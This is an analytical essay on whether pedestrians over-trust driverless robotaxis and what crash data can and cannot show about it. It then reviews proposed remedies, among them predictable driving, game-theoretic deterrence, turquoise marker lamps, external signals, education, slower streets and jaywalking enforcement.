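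The crash shows that driverless cars don't always stop in time, but it isn't evidence that the girl believed they do. She came out from between two stationary vehicles and may not have seen the Waymo, in which case she can't have been relying on it to stop. Children also run out in front of human-driven cars.

In other crashes, the pedestrian made no decision about the robotaxi. The crash that led California to suspend Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 began when a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit and dragged the person. On 26 July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. Waymo had to report the crash to NHTSA, so a simple count of robotaxi crash reports that list an injured pedestrian would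 include this person, whom a human driver hit before the collision with the Waymo.

Most reports of contact with pedestrians describe much less serious incidents. Teoh and colleagues examined 736 crashes, including some involving cars with safety drivers, and found 39 in which there was contact with a pedestrian. They thought only 6 of the 39 might have been worth reporting to the police. Some of the minor ones could involve people who stepped out carelessly and were only bumped. These would be worth studying for signs of over-trust, but the companies' descriptions are a poor basis for doing so.

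Operators write the crash descriptions in federal incident reports themselves, and they often leave things out. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the descriptions in 2,450 of these reports, then compared the results with other fields in the same reports. In 7.5% of crashes with an injury, the description didn't mention the injury, and the model classified the crash as too minor to report to the police. The model also identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. So an operator's statement that someone entered the road suddenly is weak evidence of what that person did, and no evidence of what they expected the car to do.

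### What a low injury rate can hide

Injuries can stay rare even if pedestrians take more risks, provided that the cars are better at avoiding them. Waymo reports that its cars injure pedestrians about a thirteenth as often per mile as human drivers do. This could mean that pedestrians behave as they always have and the cars are 13 times better at avoiding them, or that pedestrians take twice as many risks and the cars are about 27 times better. In the second case, about half of the seven injury crashes would be due to the extra risk-taking.

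The error could also go the other way. Many people say they feel less safe around driverless cars. If they took half as many risks near a Waymo as near other cars, the cars would be only six or seven times better at avoiding pedestrians, and the low injury rate would be partly due to people's distrust.

Miles are a poor measure of how many pedestrians a car meets. A mile past a school at 8:30 in the morning counts the same as a mile down an empty street at night. Waymo adjusts for location, which helps, but its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so it can't adjust for the time of day.

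These comparisons would miss some injuries caused by over-trust. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, which is fair for comparing crash rates because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. But suppose a woman steps out because she trusts a Waymo to stop, it does, and a human driver hits her in the next lane. Her injury wouldn't be among the seven. Neither would an injury to someone who got used to robotaxis and then stepped out in front of a human-driven car.

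People in other vehicles could also get hurt. In August 2026, a driver ran into the back of a Waymo in Denver that had been yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company. Metzger (2026) reports in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* that police cited the driver for following too closely. Teoh and colleagues explicitly don't count such crashes as involving a pedestrian.

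If pedestrians often stepped out and forced robotaxis to brake hard, other drivers might rear-end the robotaxis more often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did. The simpler explanation for the gap between these reductions is that Waymo controls its own cars and not the ones behind them, but sharp braking for pedestrians could also contribute.

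### Would growing boldness appear in the figures?

If people came to rely on the cars too much as they got used to them, pedestrian injuries per mile might rise. Waymo's figures added 50.7 million miles and one pedestrian injury crash between the March and June 2026 editions, when human drivers would have had about 12. This is reassuring about the cars, but it can't rule out a change in how pedestrians behave, because with only one crash, the underlying rate could be anywhere from far below the earlier rate to four times as high.

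Larger samples will take a while to collect. Waymo (2026) said in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that mileage and the current injury rate, they would have about five pedestrian injury crashes a year. If the rate suddenly doubled, comparing the two years before with the two years after would have only about an even chance of detecting the change. Waymo's expansion would provide data faster, but it would also add pedestrians who are new to the cars and haven't had a chance to grow bolder.

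### What data would reveal over-trust?

Near misses and ordinary crossings are far more common than injuries, and robotaxis film them constantly. The recordings could show how many seconds away the car was when the pedestrian stepped out, whether it had started to slow down, and whether the pedestrian was looking at it. Roadside cameras could measure the same things for human-driven cars at the same crossing. If people stepped out when robotaxis were fewer seconds away than human-driven cars, at the same speeds and before any braking, they would be relying more on the robotaxis.

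That would show greater reliance, but not over-trust. Researchers would also need to know how reliably the cars yield in each situation, such as at a marked crossing in daylight or between parked cars at night, and whether people leave longer gaps where they yield less reliably.

Hard braking would be easier to count, but the counts would be harder to interpret, because a robotaxi may brake sharply when a person steps out late or when its software mistakes someone waiting for a bus for someone about to cross. An increase after a software update would therefore be little evidence of a change in pedestrians' behavior. It would be more worrying if hard braking increased at the same crossings, with the same software, as local people got used to the cars.

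Researchers would still have to ask people what they were thinking. They could interview pedestrians who had just crossed in front of a robotaxi and ask whether they had noticed it was driverless, whether they had expected it to stop, and what they would have done if it hadn't. Investigators could ask people hit by a robotaxi the same questions. Someone who says "I thought it would stop" may be making excuses, so the answers would be most useful alongside video showing where they were looking.

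Researchers could test whether people carry the habit over to human-driven cars by comparing pedestrian injuries from those cars in neighbourhoods that got robotaxis early and in similar neighbourhoods that got them later. The effect would have to be fairly large to stand out from everything else that changes in a city.

The companies hold most of the recordings and have little obligation to share them. A bill in Arizona would have made operators tell the state about near misses, but it stalled in the legislature. Even if it had passed, the reports would not have included how many pedestrians the cars met. A hundred near misses in a month could be alarming if the cars had met ten thousand pedestrians, or excellent if they had met ten million.

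## What could keep pedestrians' trust in line with what the cars do?

Driving more slowly where people walk is probably the most dependable measure, because it helps a car stop even for people who trust it too much. Most other proposals try to change what pedestrians expect or how they behave. Researchers have tested how driving styles and external signals affect the way people cross, mostly in simulators. Support for identification lamps, education and street redesign comes mainly from surveys and argument.

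### Clear driving without constant yielding

Early braking gives a pedestrian time to see that a car is going to stop. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* (Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier, 2023) cites research by Zimmermann and Wettach in which cars that stopped or accelerated abruptly left pedestrians with negative emotions and little confidence. But if a car brakes early for everyone, people may come to expect it. *Efficient Behavior-aware Control of Automated Vehicles at Crosswalks* (Jayaraman, Robert and colleagues, 2020) warns that cautious driving can encourage people to step into the road to force a car to yield.

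But a car can be predictable without always yielding. It could brake early whenever it is going to yield and otherwise keep a steady speed, so that pedestrians learn to tell when it will yield.

Jayaraman and colleagues designed a controller to be less cautious without being less safe. It predicts whether a pedestrian will accept the gap in front of the car from five measurements, including how long she has waited and how fast she is walking. It then plans about 5 seconds ahead, balancing progress against a smooth ride, but rejects any plan in which the car's predicted position overlaps with hers. In simulations, it avoided collisions across a wider range of accepted gaps than a simpler controller with fixed rules.

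The simulated pedestrians always used the crosswalk, decided only at the start of a gap and didn't learn from experience. The simulations therefore leave out jaywalkers and people who step out late, and can't show whether this way of driving would make anyone less bold. Testing that would require real people to meet the same car many times.

### A small penalty for stepping out

A more controversial proposal is to give pedestrians a reason to doubt that the car will yield. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) turned the game of chicken into a series of decisions. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian each move one or two squares towards the point where their paths cross. Slowing down loses time, but colliding is much worse. Under the best strategy for both, each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but is never certain to. If they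 can signal intent only through their position, some chance of a collision always remains, and this stops pedestrians from going first every time.

The decision rule used earlier shows how large the threat must be. It deters a pedestrian if

chance of the penalty × size of the penalty > time saved

If crossing now saves a pedestrian 30 seconds, and she would wait a million seconds to avoid being hit, then a chance of being hit of about 1 in 33,000 is enough to make her wait. But Waymo was completing about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026. If one pedestrian in every hundred rides stepped out anyway, cars that hit 1 in 33,000 of them would hit five or six people a year, about as many as Waymo's cars currently injure across all their cities.

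In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) say that deliberately provoking crashes is undesirable and unethical. They suggest replacing the rare collision with a milder but more frequent penalty, such as sounding a horn, spraying water or driving close enough to make the pedestrian uncomfortable. They explore the last option, and Camara and Fox (2020) developed a way to estimate this discomfort from recordings of pedestrians and human drivers.

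A milder penalty has to be much more likely to deter pedestrians. If a close approach feels as bad as waiting 60 seconds, the car must approach closely half the time to deter someone who would save 30 seconds. If it feels only as bad as waiting 3 seconds, even a close approach every time won't deter that person. Soni and Fox estimated that pedestrians treated a collision with their very slow vehicle as being as bad as waiting 3 seconds, and Camara and Fox report a similar figure for pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory. In virtual reality, where a car could hit them, participants cared far more about avoiding a collision than about saving time.

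Using personal space is also hard to do safely on ordinary roads. People's personal zone extends to about 1.2 metres. With hard braking and a half-second delay, a car heading towards someone can stop within that distance only if it is travelling below about 7 km/h. So the milder penalty is practical mainly at very low speeds, where trusting a car too much is least dangerous.

Soni and Fox's experiment is the first test of the model with a real vehicle. When a pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time and the vehicle 43%. These percentages are weak evidence about deterrence, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. The model predicted fairly well how the chance of having given way rose as people approached the vehicle. But the experiment didn't include a vehicle that always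 yielded for comparison, so it can't show whether the threat made people less willing to step out.

The ethical objections are serious. Camara and Fox point out that engineers have almost never designed a civilian system to deliberately harm members of the public. If a programmed threat killed someone, a court might treat the programming as premeditation. They also compare milder penalties to Facebook's widely condemned experiment of showing users negative news without their consent.

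In a consultation that opened in November 2018, the UK's law commissions asked whether a car should ever "edge through" pedestrians, which could injure someone who didn't move. According to the Scottish Law Commission, about 60 of the 125 respondents to this question were strongly against it and about 30 argued for it, mostly with restrictions. Fox, its strongest supporter, compared the threat of injury to nuclear deterrence because it would be carried out extremely rarely. Several opponents worried about disabled people. A threat can't deter a blind pedestrian who doesn't know the car is there, and a wheelchair user may be unable to get out of its way. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, said that edging forward to encourage people to move might be acceptable, but distinguished this from deliberately allowing contact.

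Even if the threat works, it matches trust to the car's behavior by making the car less reliable. People who haven't heard about the change would then trust the car too much, including those whose expectations were accurate before.

### Should driverless cars carry a label?

Labeling driverless cars would help pedestrians avoid mistaking a human-driven car for a driverless one. They would also know not to look for a nod from someone in the driver's seat. But the label could lead them to believe that the car is certain to stop.

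The experiments described earlier had mixed results. People watching video clips wanted slightly more room when a car was labelled as self-driving, but people in a computer simulation crossed slightly sooner when driverless cars were colour-coded. Neither experiment tested a label on a real street.

Regulators are considering a turquoise lamp that shows when a car is driving itself. In October 2026, the UN working party on vehicle lighting discussed the first draft of a regulation for these lamps, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the colour, and the chair asked for an official text for the next session. Under the task force chair's proposals, the lamps would switch on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. Technical specifications from June,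 also on GlobalAutoRegs, rule out manual switching.

Here is how the lamp rules and proposals compare:

| Place | Position |
|---|---|
| UN vehicle regulations | First draft discussed in October 2026; each country would decide whether to require the lamps |
| United States | SAE International has a recommended practice, which is guidance and not law |
| China | A draft standard from 2023 or earlier uses the same turquoise |
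| United Kingdom | Takes part in the UN system; some respondents to the law commissions' 2018–2019 consultation raised labelling |

SAE International revised its guidance, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), last December. In 2023, German and industry experts demonstrated a car that followed both this guidance and the Chinese draft, according to *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps* (2023) from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the talks. A common colour would help pedestrians who travel, but UNECE's *TF AVSR* leaves unresolved whether the lamps might conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

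The dispute over the lamps is mostly about matters other than pedestrians' trust. UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a proposal from September, supports them for the sake of social acceptance, traffic enforcement and emergency vehicles. An industry position paper, UNECE's *UN R48*, opposes making them compulsory because nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit on real roads, and because people could attack marked cars or fake the signal. The objection about safety is fair. Research on the lamps has included a survey of drivers in four countries (UNECE's *ADS vehicle marker lamps*, 2025) and customer studies by Mercedes-Benz (described in *ADS Marker Lamps*). Drivers and customers may like the lamps even if the lamps don't make pedestrians safer.

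A lamp like this is less likely to mislead people than a light that means "I am yielding", because it doesn't indicate what the car will do next. The September proposal also rules out flashing, which people could take as an invitation to cross. But the lamp doesn't show how well the car drives. The Mercedes-Benz studies concern level 3 cars, which need a human driver to take over when asked. If the same lamp appeared on those cars and on every company's robotaxis, pedestrians might expect all of them to yield equally reliably.

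Researchers could test the lamps properly by driving the same car the same way with a lamp on and with it off, and comparing when pedestrians step out and where they look.

### Signals that promise less

A signal that describes what the car is doing is safer than one that tells pedestrians to cross, because a car can't guarantee that the whole road is clear. Given the failures in simulators, the signal should come on only once the car has detected the pedestrian and is already slowing for her. Waiting until then would lose some of the time that signals are meant to save.

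A design meant to increase trust can conflict with this advice, as a survey by Bonneviot and colleagues shows. They showed 731 people videos of three systems. The first used light bands on the car, including green arrows and a pedestrian symbol to show that it was safe to cross. The second displayed an animated driver on the windscreen, who smiled and opened his arms. The third was a row of connected poles along the road, with traffic lights for pedestrians and vehicles.

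All three increased people's stated trust and willingness to cross. The poles did best, followed by the animated driver and then the light bands. But Bonneviot and colleagues counted more trust and willingness to cross as a better experience, so a design could score higher because people trusted the car too much. Too much trust could be dangerous in one of their videos, where a pedestrian crosses in front of a stopped car and a second car overtakes it. Green arrows on the first car would signal that it was safe to cross, even though the second car had not stopped.

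The poles could justify some extra trust. They are designed to detect pedestrians and vehicles, estimate stopping distances and stop a vehicle if there is a problem. That could help when a car fails to detect a pedestrian, as long as the poles detect her. Placing poles every 5 metres would be expensive, since each kilometre would need about 200. The survey measured what people said they would do, so it is better evidence of the designs' appeal than of their safety.

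### Teaching people what the cars can't do

General reassurance that driverless cars are safe could make over-trust worse. In one field experiment described earlier, positive information appeared to increase drivers' trust and their risky behaviour. Teaching people when a car can't stop would be more useful. Some respondents to the law commissions wanted companies to disclose known weaknesses, such as low objects that a car can't detect.

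A simulated near miss might teach people to check that a car is slowing down. In the Leeds simulator, the second time the light misled participants, far fewer were on the road when the car passed. But both failures happened in one session, so it is unclear how long the lesson would last or whether people would apply it on a real street.

Children need simpler rules, such as waiting until the car has stopped and then checking the next lane. A lesson could also show them that a car's sensors can't see through a parked van. Guerra and colleagues mention safe routes to school campaigns, which many cities already use to encourage walking, and lessons about driverless cars could fit into these. A fair test of the lessons would be to observe how children cross some weeks later, because a child who can repeat a rule in class may still forget it at the kerb.

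### Slower streets and more places to cross

Lower speeds reduce the harm from over-trust without requiring anyone to change their mind. Camara and Fox's idea of a "trust zone" helps to show why. This is the range of distances at which the car can still stop but the pedestrian can't get out of its way without its help. Closer than that, even a perfect car hits her. Here are the distances for someone who takes 3 seconds to cross a lane, with hard braking and a half-second delay:

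| Car's speed | Car can't stop in time | She depends on the car to brake | She gets across anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h (19 mph) | Under 8.5 m | 8.5–25 m | Over 25 m |
| 48 km/h (30 mph) | Under 18 m | 18–40 m | Over 40 m |
| 56 km/h (35 mph) | Under 23 m | 23–47 m | Over 47 m |

A pedestrian who wrongly expects every car to stop might step out 15 metres ahead of one. If the car detects her, it can avoid hitting her at 30 km/h but not at 48 km/h. Guerra and colleagues point out that cities could cap driverless cars' speed fairly easily, because companies can program them to obey. Trips would take longer, however. At a constant speed, a kilometre takes 120 seconds at 30 km/h, compared with 75 seconds at 48 km/h, although traffic lights and queues would often make the real difference smaller.

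Guerra and colleagues also recommend shorter blocks, more crossings between intersections and narrower streets. Their survey offers some support for closer crossings. When all the cars were driverless, the odds of choosing to jaywalk were 32% lower if the nearest traffic lights were within a minute's walk than if they were 2.5 minutes away. With no driverless cars, the odds were 27% lower. When half the cars were driverless, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Walks of 1.5 or 2 minutes made no significant difference compared with 2.5 minutes in any scenario. A minute's walk is about 84 metres, so lights might need to be no more than about 170 metres apart to have much effect. Respondents were answering a questionnaire, and people in a hurry may be less patient.

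Narrowing a street might lead more people to jaywalk, since wide roads discouraged people in the survey from doing so. But they would spend less time in the road and, if traffic was also slower, the cars would be better able to stop for them. A city that counted only jaywalkers could wrongly conclude that the narrowing had failed.

### Enforcing jaywalking laws

Fines could discourage people from stepping out, whatever they believe about the car. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), a game theory paper, assumes that fear of being caught makes pedestrians less willing to jaywalk, but this assumption isn't evidence that fines work. The police officer in the virtual pizza-delivery game did reduce jaywalking, but he caught people half the time.

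Real enforcement is usually much weaker. Guerra and colleagues report that Philadelphia issued an average of nine jaywalking tickets a year. Even if people there jaywalked only 100,000 times a year, which is surely too low, the chance of a ticket each time would be less than 1 in 10,000.

Driverless cars could make enforcement of rules on crossing the road much stricter, because their cameras record everyone who steps in front of them. Several respondents to the UK consultation suggested making it an offence to obstruct the cars and using their recordings as evidence. Camara and Fox describe reports that Shenzhen in China had tested facial recognition for fining jaywalkers, and police could use the same technology on recordings from robotaxis. The walking and cycling charity Sustrans opposed any new law against crossing where people wish. A group of rights-of-way managers noted that most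 rural roads in Britain have no pavement, so people have to walk in the road.

Jaywalking enforcement also doesn't apply to people who trust cars too much while crossing legally, such as someone who walks onto a marked crossing without looking, in front of a car that hasn't detected her.
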